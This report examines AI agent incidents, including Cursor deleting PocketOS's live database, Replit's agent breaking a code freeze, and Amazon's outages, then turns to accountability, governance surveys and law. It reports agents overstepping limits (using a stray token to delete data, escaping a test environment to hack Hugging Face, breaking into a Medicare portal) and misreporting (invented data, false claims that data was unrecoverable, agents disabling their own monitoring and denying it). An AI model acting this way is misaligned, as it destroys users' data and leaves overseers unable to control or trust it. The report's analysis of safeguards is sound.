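PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

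The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's data. For this it needed a token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent deleted the volume, which held the company's live data, in nine seconds.

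PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. One of them, as the agent later quoted it, banned destructive commands in the software that tracks versions of code unless the user asked for them. Deleting cloud storage is a different and more harmful kind of command, but a new employee would probably have understood that the ban covered it too. No software enforced the rule for either kind of command. According to Crane, Cursor also advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy a live system, but these did not stop the deletion.

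Railway had its own safeguard, but it did not apply to agents working this way. Railway had built it for people using its web dashboard, who had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. When a program sent the same request directly, as agents often do, Railway deleted the volume at once without asking for confirmation.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so he spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

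Railway kept some backups in the same volume as the data and others elsewhere in case of disaster. Crane believed the newer backups were gone because they had been stored with the data. He alerted the company publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later it still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway's chief executive had the data restored within 30 minutes of speaking to Crane, who announced the recovery on Sunday. Most of the outage therefore came from not knowing that a backup existed.

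Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that the company already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, though he conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because Railway's narrower tokens mainly limit where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do there. A token meant only for editing web addresses and restricted to the live project might still have been able to delete the live database.

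Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the company's 48-hour delay on deletions now also covers those requested by programs, and that Railway now delays deleting backups too. Railway also promised to make each token's level of access clearer. The delay protects the data, but an agent could still take a live system offline until somebody notices and reverses the deletion. Crane had asked for more, including published recovery times and a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself.

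The missing delay had affected at least one other customer eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April. A staff member replied that deletions requested by programs were immediate and permanent, as the documentation said. Nothing in the exchange suggests that an agent was involved. Railway added the delay only after Crane's post, which drew more than 6.8 million views within a few days. A firm that treats such support requests as warnings may fix the problem without public pressure.

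### Replit's code freeze

PocketOS's experience closely resembles an earlier one. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, whose agent builds software from written descriptions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so nobody, including the agent, was supposed to change the live system. But the agent could still reach the live database while doing development work, so the freeze depended on the agent following an instruction. After deleting the database, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he recovered it anyway. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) adds that the agent had made up data.

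Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Separating the databases enforces the freeze instead of relying on the agent to obey it.

Separating an agent from the live system can also fail, as it did at PocketOS. The company had a staging environment, but the agent could read a file containing a token that worked in both staging and the live system. An organisation that wants to keep an agent out of its live system has to know where its passwords and tokens are, including the many created before it had any agents.

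Press reports on both cases gave a lot of space to the explanations the agents wrote when their users asked for them. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and Cursor's listed the rules it had broken. These explanations are weak evidence about causes, because a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake from the conversation, whether or not that account matches what produced the action. The record of which commands ran, and under which login, is much better evidence. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the data could be restored, which could be checked, and Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement next time.

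### Amazon's outages

Amazon's outages are harder to reconstruct because the company disputes much of the reporting. In December 2025, one of the company's 39 regions had an outage of Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times, citing four employees, blamed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. Amazon replied that a user had caused the outage by setting up access incorrectly, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand.

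AWS told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it differently. But a senior employee had told the Financial Times that engineers let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. Both accounts could be true, because an agent working under an engineer's role can do whatever that role allows, and someone who lets it work alone will not notice that the role allows too much.

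If Kiro asks for approval by default, either the engineer approved the harmful action or somebody had turned the requests off. Amazon's statements don't make clear which, and the remedies differ. If the engineer approved the action, the request may have needed to be clearer, but if somebody had turned the requests off, the team needs a rule about when people may do that.

Amazon said it received no customer enquiries about the interruption, and the employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable". GeekWire reports that the Financial Times counted at least two AWS outages caused by AI coding tools, but Amazon says the second never affected AWS. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access.

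Amazon's retail outages in March 2026 did far more damage. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including six hours in which customers could not check out or see prices. An internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the document, reported that this reference had been removed before managers met to discuss the outages.

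Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems should have contained one team's mistake. That is a fair point about its systems, but the bad advice is still relevant. If a junior engineer had given the same advice, an honest reviewer would have asked where it came from and why nobody checked it.

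NDTV, drawing on internal documents obtained by Business Insider, links Amazon's AI assistant Q to the outage of 2 March, which led to about 120,000 lost orders. The outage of 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders, and the documents attribute it to a change released without going through the formal documentation and approval process. On these figures, the outage with a reported link to AI accounts for less than 2% of the orders lost on the two days, although news reports can leave the impression that AI caused the largest outage.

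This case is also a poor example of an agent acting on its own, because an engineer read the advice and acted on it. Roytburg quotes Amazon as saying that "an agent" had inferred the advice, while Amazon's published statement refers to "an AI tool". The engineer's judgement and whatever review the change received should have stopped the mistake.

### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

Amazon's best-known response to the outages may never have existed in the form most people heard about. According to the Financial Times' report, as described in Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026), Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as already in force, but Amazon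 told Fortune that it required no such sign-off.

Other measures are better documented. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes stricter rules for about 335 of the systems that matter most to shoppers, such as ordering and payments. NDTV reports that for 90 days engineers had to record each change in an internal approval tool, pass automated checks and get two people to review it. Treadwell called this "controlled friction".

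Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements "for engineers working with AI tools". That can be literally true if the reset applied to all engineers who changed those systems, whether or not they used AI. The evidence indicates that Amazon temporarily tightened review for critical systems, but the report of a permanent rule singling out juniors who use AI remains disputed.

Either rule would probably have caught some mistakes, but they take very different amounts of reviewers' time. Suppose ten junior engineers each make five AI-assisted changes a day, and a senior engineer needs ten minutes to check each one properly. Checking all 50 would take more than eight hours, so the senior engineer would either do nothing else or start approving changes without reading them. A firm can avoid much of this work by limiting the extra review to systems where a mistake is expensive, as the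 reset did.

More reviewers might not have prevented the outage of 5 March, because the change that caused it bypassed the approval process. Software that blocks unapproved changes addresses that problem more directly. The reset's automated checks may do this, and Treadwell promised both rule-based and AI-based safeguards in the longer term. To find out whether the friction itself helped, Amazon would have to compare outages on the 335 systems with those on similar systems outside the reset.

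### Invented references in a government report

A mistake outside software is less likely to take a system down, so it may go unnoticed until someone with the right knowledge reads the work. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report on the computer system that helps to impose penalties on welfare recipients. The department had commissioned it from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic work that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

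The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would refund part of the fee. The corrected report omitted the false references and disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI language model. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

Nothing in the disclosure indicates that the software acted on files or accounts by itself, so it was probably a drafting tool rather than an agent. Permissions and approval requests would therefore have made little difference. The safeguard was review, first by the consultancy and then by the department that paid for the report, but neither caught the false references.

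Rudge recognised one of the false references because he knew the supposed author's field and had never heard of the book. Reviewers without that knowledge could still have looked it up. Checking 150 references at two minutes each would take five hours, and that time would cost a small part of a fee this size. A senior reviewer who reads for the argument may skip the footnotes, because a human author who invented a source would be committing fraud, which reviewers don't normally expect. An invented source is an ordinary error for a language model, so the organisation has to assign someone to look for it.

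### A breach disclosed months later

An agent may harm an organisation other than the one supervising it. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. The Australian government learned of this only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at the time that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

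Neither the portal's defences nor any limits OpenAI had placed on the agent kept it out of the portal. OpenAI's delay in disclosing the incident was the failure that caused the most public anger. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that officials were furious that OpenAI took months. Canberra may have been slow too, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays there.

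Late reporting does its own harm, even when the breach turns out to be minor. A system's operator cannot close the gap, work out which files the agent read or warn anyone affected until it knows about the breach. An operator that keeps access records for 60 days would have deleted its June records by the time it heard about the breach in September.

Reporting also depends on records that the agent cannot interfere with. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

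### Which safeguard failed?

The table sorts the cases by the safeguard whose failure mattered most. PocketOS appears twice because excessive access caused the deletion and poor recovery prolonged the loss.

| Safeguard | Case | How it failed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for editing web addresses could also delete the live database | Rental firms lost their records for a weekend |
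| Access | AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected | A brief interruption to one service in one region |
| Approval | Replit, July 2025 | The agent had to ask before changing anything, but only because its instructions said so | Lemkin lost a live database and then recovered it |
| Review | Amazon's shopping site, 2 March 2026 | An engineer reportedly acted on an AI tool's outdated advice | About 120,000 lost orders |
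| Review | Deloitte's report, 2025 | The consultancy and its client missed invented references | A partial refund and a corrected report |
| Recovery | PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway took more than a day to establish that it had a usable backup | A much longer outage |
| Reporting | Medicare portal, June 2026 | The government heard about the breach only in September | Months in which the operator could not respond |

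Some of these cases could fit another category. The deletion by Replit's agent could count as an access failure, since the agent should not have been able to reach the live database, and Replit's main remedy was to remove that access. The Cost Explorer outage could count as an approval failure if somebody had turned off Kiro's requests for approval.

The choice of category also affects who looks responsible. Amazon calls the December outage an access problem, which puts the blame on the engineer rather than Kiro. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, although PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could find it. Railway's chief executive called the agent a "rogue customer AI", but Railway's own software had carried out the deletion immediately. Each of them can point to a real failure, because several failures had to combine to cause the harm. Either a token with narrower permissions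 or a delay before deletion would have protected PocketOS's live data.

Managers will find it more useful to ask which safeguard would have worked without relying on anyone's attention. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, written instructions failed, and the vendors responded with technical limits. The AWS remedy relies on peer reviewers, so it is likely to weaken if they become busy or used to approving access.

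### Do these incidents mean that agents are dangerous?

People make the same mistakes. Amazon's claim that a misconfigured role could cause an outage with any tool is self-serving but plausible, and the Railway customer who lost a volume on 13 April may well have deleted it without an agent's help. To show that delegation made such accidents more common, a researcher would have to compare how often agents and people cause them in similar work.

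Abdelwahab argues that agents can make accidents worse than people would. A person knows why they are running a command and will usually stop and ask for help once they realise they have made a mistake, whereas an agent tends to continue and may do more damage while trying to repair the first error. PocketOS's agent fits the first part of this argument, since it deleted live data to fix an unrelated login. But Railway had an interest in emphasising the agent's behaviour, and Abdelwahab gives no figures.

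The cases also don't show how often agents cause harm, because people rarely post about agents that work without incident. Crane's first post may also give a misleading impression of his view of AI. He told Leib that he remained "extremely bullish" on it and would keep using it every day.

Many failures also go unreported. Crane had a large audience and a strong reason to complain, while an established firm can repair the damage quietly. Amazon investigates its operational incidents internally, but only about one a year leads to a full public account, according to The Stack. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent small companies and dramatic losses. A wrong payment to a supplier or a small error in a client's contract is unlikely to appear in the news.

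Even a firm with complete records may have too few to measure how often rare disasters happen. If its agents have finished 10,000 tasks without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300, by the rule for clean samples given earlier. An invoice agent that handles 400 invoices on each of 250 working days completes 100,000 tasks a year, and at that rate it would have about 30 serious incidents.

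The table also cannot show which safeguard is weakest, because it contains only failures. Firms rarely publish cases in which an approval request prevented a deletion. Anthropic did publish a near miss, described earlier, in which Claude tried to use an administrator's role at the company. If firms recorded near misses, they could see how often each safeguard worked as well as how often it failed.

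### Can incident databases and surveys fill the gap?

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents. Their databases make cases easier to find, but they can't be used to calculate an incident rate because they don't record how many tasks agents completed. The number of entries can rise because agents cause more harm, more people use them, or journalists become more interested.

The entries also repeat their sources' mistakes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press reports, includes Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which dates PocketOS's loss to "Friday, April 25". April 25 was a Saturday, and Crane's post dates the deletion to April 24. Leib's otherwise careful report describes Cursor as Railway's product, although the two companies are separate. Someone relying on that report to count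 failures by vendor would assign this one to the wrong company.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry in an international AI incident monitor, with an AI-written summary. It records "significant data loss", which was reasonable the day after the deletion. Railway had restored the data by the time most people read about the case, but the entry still lists the loss. Anyone who adds up harm from such entries will overstate it unless they check what happened next.

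Disputed cases can also become standard examples before anyone has settled the facts. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* uses Amazon's retail outages to illustrate the risks of deploying AI in live systems. It reports Amazon's denial, but its description of the damage highlights the six-hour outage, which internal documents reported by Business Insider attribute to a skipped approval process. The case illustrates the risk of releasing changes too easily at least as well as it illustrates the risk of using agents.

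Surveys also reach firms that have never made the news, but most surveys of agent incidents come from companies that sell security software and benefit when customers worry. The results depend heavily on how an incident is defined. If the definition includes any attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions, a firm whose controls blocked the attempt will report an incident, just as a firm that lost a database will.

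Many respondents may also be unable to answer accurately, because most organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. These organisations might blame an agent for an employee's mistake, or never learn that an agent had made one. A larger survey would not fix this, because respondents would still lack the records.

A useful rate of harmful incidents would need a fixed definition of harm, a count of all the tasks agents attempted, and firms' reports of incidents, including those that never became public. No public source yet combines these. A single firm can come close for its own agents if each has a separate identity and the firm logs blocked actions, reversals and losses alongside completed tasks. It would still miss errors nobody noticed, but it could tell whether its agents did better or worse after it changed a permission or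 replaced a model.

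## Who answers when an agent gets it wrong?

After several of these incidents, the companies involved blamed one another. An organisation can avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance who is responsible for each agent and by keeping records of what the agent does. These arrangements settle who inside the organisation explains and fixes a mistake, but they rarely change legal responsibility, which usually lies with the organisation itself.

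### Owners, registers, logs and escalation

An agent owner needs the power to change the agent's instructions, cut its permissions and switch it off. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends linking each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A named person is the safest choice, because members of a department can each assume that somebody else has dealt with a warning, and a supervising agent needs an owner too.

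Large firms may divide the work. IMDA says PwC Singapore does this for a system that drafts parts of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for making sure people oversee the system. A risk team advises on access and controls, the developers manage updates and watch for changes in the model, and users check each draft. If an update introduces an error and a user approves it, the developers and the user must both explain their part in it, but the owner still has to make sure somebody fixes it.

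A register lists every agent with its owner, purpose and permissions. IMDA recommends issuing all agent identities from one central system so the organisation can spot unusual ones and remove those it no longer needs. Without a register, an agent can keep running with all its access after its owner has left the firm.

An agent's log should connect each action to a person's instruction. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire, quoted in ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, wants records of who or what started the work, what evidence and tools the agent used, what it changed and which checks the work passed. Making that connection is simple when an employee types a request, but an invoice agent works from standing instructions that somebody may have written months ago, so its log has to record which version was in force and who approved it.

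An escalation rule states which cases the agent must hand over, who receives them and what happens if nobody replies. IMDA suggests refusing the action by default when the approver is unreachable. Its framework also describes Dayos, an automation company that scored each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve its fixes for another 30%, and the agent may not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos gives no error rates, so it is unclear how well the rule works.

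Staff also need an escalation rule. A clerk who quietly corrects an agent's mistake fixes one invoice, but the agent will repeat the mistake until the owner hears about it.

### How many firms have these arrangements?

The best independent figures come from a survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 84% of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework, although most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. The survey covered AI in general, and only in a heavily regulated industry. Someone accountable for the framework may also not know who owns a particular agent. The regulators' 2026 survey also covers agents, and Whittaker (2026) expects the results by the end of the year.

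Most of the figures about agents come from companies that sell software or advice. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* gives the size of Deloitte's survey. Okta, which sells identity software, produced *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), and AvePoint, another software vendor, commissioned Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026). Two more figures come from Cloud Security Alliance surveys, as reported in a vendor's blog post, Roval AI's *State of AI Agent Governance Survey 2026* (2026), and in The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*.

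| What the survey measured | Result | Who produced it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person accountable for the AI framework | 84% of firms | Financial regulators | Lewis Silkin |
| No individual role accountable for AI | A third of enterprises | Wharton, a business school | ITPro |
| No idea whom to contact about an AI problem | A third of 2,025 office workers | Asana, a software vendor | ITPro |
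| A register of agents, updated in real time | 21% of organisations | Cloud Security Alliance | Roval AI |
| A formal process for retiring agents | 21% of organisations | Cloud Security Alliance | The Paypers |
| "Mature" governance of agents | 21% of 3,235 leaders | Deloitte, a consultancy | GRC Report |
| Confidence about where agents are and what they may do | Fewer than half of over 300 security executives | Okta, a vendor | Okta |
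| Unable to account for unsanctioned agent activity | 21.1% of organisations | AvePoint, a vendor | Osterman Research |

Four of the results are about 21%, but they measure different things, so they do not confirm one another. "Mature" is a matter of judgement, and a consultancy has a reason to set the standard high. Still, these surveys suggest that far fewer firms keep a current register of agents than have somebody in charge of AI generally.

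In a survey covered by The Paypers, 38% of organisations require human approval when an agent exceeds its scope, 24% require a log entry and only 11% block the action automatically. A log entry helps the firm investigate afterwards but doesn't stop a payment. Help Net Security reports that security, development, engineering and IT teams often share responsibility for agents' access, and that some organisations could not identify any owner.

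### One wrong payment

Suppose the invoice agent described earlier pays a supplier $1,900 for office chairs. A week later the supplier sends the same invoice under a new number. The matching rule compares the supplier, the items and the price with the order, but does not check whether the firm has already paid. The agent schedules the second payment, and a manager releases it in a batch of 60.

| What the log records | Person it leads to | Could that person have prevented the payment? |
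|---|---|---|
| A second invoice arrives | The supplier's billing clerk | Yes, by not billing twice |
| The agent matches it under version 4 of the rule | The agent owner, who approved version 4 | Yes, by adding a check for earlier payments |
| The agent schedules it without asking, because it is below $2,000 | The finance director, who agreed to that limit | Only by lowering the limit, which would send clerks many correct invoices as well |
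| The manager releases the run | The manager | Hardly, because the release screen does not list earlier payments |

The manager approved the payment, but checking all 60 payments at three minutes each would have taken three hours, and looking up old payments would have taken longer. The owner could have prevented this payment and every later one like it with a single change to the rule. An investigator who asks only who approved the payment will blame the manager and overlook the owner.

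Whether the owner deserves blame depends on what the owner knew. If a clerk reported a similar duplicate in January, the owner had a clear warning. If the clerk corrected it without telling anybody, the owner may have had no reason to suspect a gap in the rule. The agent's log cannot show which happened, so the firm also needs a record of the problems staff report.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this manager's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

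Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. They had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator and had to infer its level from another tank, which gave a false reading. Management had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

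Her discussion of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is closer to the problem of approval requests. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. A vendor can argue in the same way that an agent that asked for approval before a harmful action worked as designed, so the fault must lie with whoever clicked "approve".

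The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. The manufacturer was blamed rather than the technician, partly because the technician could not have known about the overdoses and partly because the accidents were investigated for months before they were publicised.

An approver fits Elish's description if the request leaves out what they need to know, if they lack the time or expertise to judge it, or if their employer would punish them for refusing. The manager in the example fits because of the missing payment history and the size of the run. A clerk does not fit if they are shown both invoices side by side, have time to compare them and approve the second without reading it. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects to explanations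 that stop at their mistakes.

Audits of approvers can create the same problem. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast responses may indicate that people are approving without thinking. But if a firm disciplines its fastest approvers without checking how many requests they receive, it may be punishing them for a workload caused by its own staffing decision.

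Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. She chose a few famous accidents, so her article cannot show how often this happens in offices. Blame may sometimes shift in the opposite direction, since some managers in the experiment described earlier assigned part of the responsibility to an "AI employee".

One of her cases did later end in a conviction. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver was also at fault, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was the only person involved to receive a criminal sentence.

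### Why somebody still has to answer

A firm needs someone to explain an agent's mistake to the supplier and stop it from happening again, even when nobody controlled the particular action and it can seem unfair to hold anybody responsible for it. Baum and colleagues address this problem by separating answerability from blame. A person who delegates to an agent must be able to explain and justify how they set it up and supervised it, because they had the chance to take precautions beforehand. They owe this explanation even if they did nothing wrong, and whether they also deserve blame is a separate question.

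On this view, the owner's responsibility depends on whether the instructions and later checks were good enough for the owner's role and the risks involved, even though the owner never saw the second invoice. Others have duties too, so several people may have to answer for one mistake. For example, the vendor must supply software that people can supervise, and the employer must choose a competent supervisor.

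The argument is persuasive, but few workplaces separate answering for a failure from being blamed for it. An owner who explains three failures in a year may get a poor appraisal even if each explanation was good. A firm can reduce this risk by giving the owner authority that matches the role. If the owner asks to pause the agent and a director refuses, the director should answer for what happens next. Baum and colleagues go further and argue that there is a duty to postpone using a system that people cannot properly oversee.

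### What European law requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act puts specific duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 mainly requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, notice unexpected behaviour and stop them. Overseers must also be aware of automation bias. Baum and colleagues point out that oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so whether a particular arrangement for overseeing an agent satisfies Article 14 depends on the case.

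Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The requirements for authority and support bear directly on Elish's concern, because a firm that appoints an overseer with no power to intervene would not comply.

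Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the part of the Act containing both articles now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. According to the National Law Review (2026), these include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that other high-risk deadlines have moved to 2028.

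A firm whose agent ranks job applicants therefore has about a year to prepare. An agent that only matches suppliers' invoices is probably not on the high-risk list, so these duties would not apply to it even after that year, though other laws already do.

### Why a reviewer's approval does not protect the firm

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main responsibility belongs to the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data. If a firm has an agent email its customers, the firm is normally the controller. An employee who approves the emails acts on the firm's behalf and does not take over its responsibility. According to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, this is true even of an employee the firm has appointed to ensure compliance.

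A lawyer kept receiving marketing from juris, a German legal database company, after objecting to it. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held in the resulting case that a company cannot escape liability merely by showing that somebody acting under its authority failed to follow instructions. By the same reasoning, a firm whose AI agent sends a customer's file to the wrong person could not defend itself just by naming the employee who approved the email.

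Careless approval may even leave the firm worse off. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and under European regulators' guidance, a token approval does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. If someone approves hundreds of loan refusals without reading them, those refusals may still count in law as fully automated.

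### Singapore's framework and the rules for finance and law

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the voluntary IMDA framework, launched in January, covers organisations that build or buy agents. These organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework recommends human approval before irreversible actions, including payments. Ignoring it is not in itself an offence, but a court might consult it when deciding what a careful firm would have done.

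Financial regulators can rely on existing duties of supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, warned in its annual oversight report in December 2025 that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. It added that agents' many steps can make results hard to trace, and suggested that firms consider where to keep a person involved and how to track what agents do. FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a brokerage must still supervise work it gives to software.

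Britain already has a legal version of the named owner. Its regime for senior managers in finance gives each manager defined responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can act against that manager if they show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This ties personal liability to what the manager could have done, which is a better test than who gave the final approval. JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) lists AI among British supervisors' priorities for 2026 and says their AI consortium is due to publish a report that covers agents.

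American lawyers work under a rule that fits AI agents well. Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's model rules requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that non-lawyers who help them act in ways compatible with the lawyers' own professional duties. In 2012 the association changed "assistants" in the rule's title to "assistance", partly to cover outside services. In its 2024 opinion on generative AI, the association drew on this rule and said that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

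This is close to how a firm treats a junior. The lawyer may delegate research but remains responsible for what goes to the client or the court. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted invented cases from ChatGPT and then stood by them. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. The model rules bind lawyers only where a state has adopted them. Rule 5.3 requires only reasonable efforts, so a lawyer who supervised carefully may escape discipline, while the firm still has to compensate the client.

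### What a firm's system tells its customers

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on a firm's liability for what its software tells a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the flight, and the airline refused to pay.

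Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

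A firm would be unwise to count on avoiding liability by blaming its software, although the decision does not bind other courts. The chatbot could only answer questions, and Moffatt received compensation for relying on wrong information. The case therefore leaves open whether a firm must honour a deal that an agent had no authority to make.

### When can a developer be liable?

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports on a case that tests the developer's responsibility. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that an agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November.

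OpenAI has announced that the break-in happened, but the rest of California's case is so far only alleged. According to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing its technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, adds that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal wrong against the public as a whole. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

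Even if California wins, the result may not help a firm whose purchased agent makes a mistake. OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents it was testing, so the court will not have to divide responsibility between a vendor and a customer. Florida's earlier suit is more relevant to that question. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists two counts of negligence and two of product liability among the suit's ten counts. If courts treat AI software as a product, developers could be liable for defects in it. But Florida's suit concerns harm from ChatGPT's conversations, not an agent's actions at work.

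A new EU directive treats software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It does not cover a company's purely financial losses, so it would not help a firm that had paid a supplier twice.

### How contracts and insurance divide the loss

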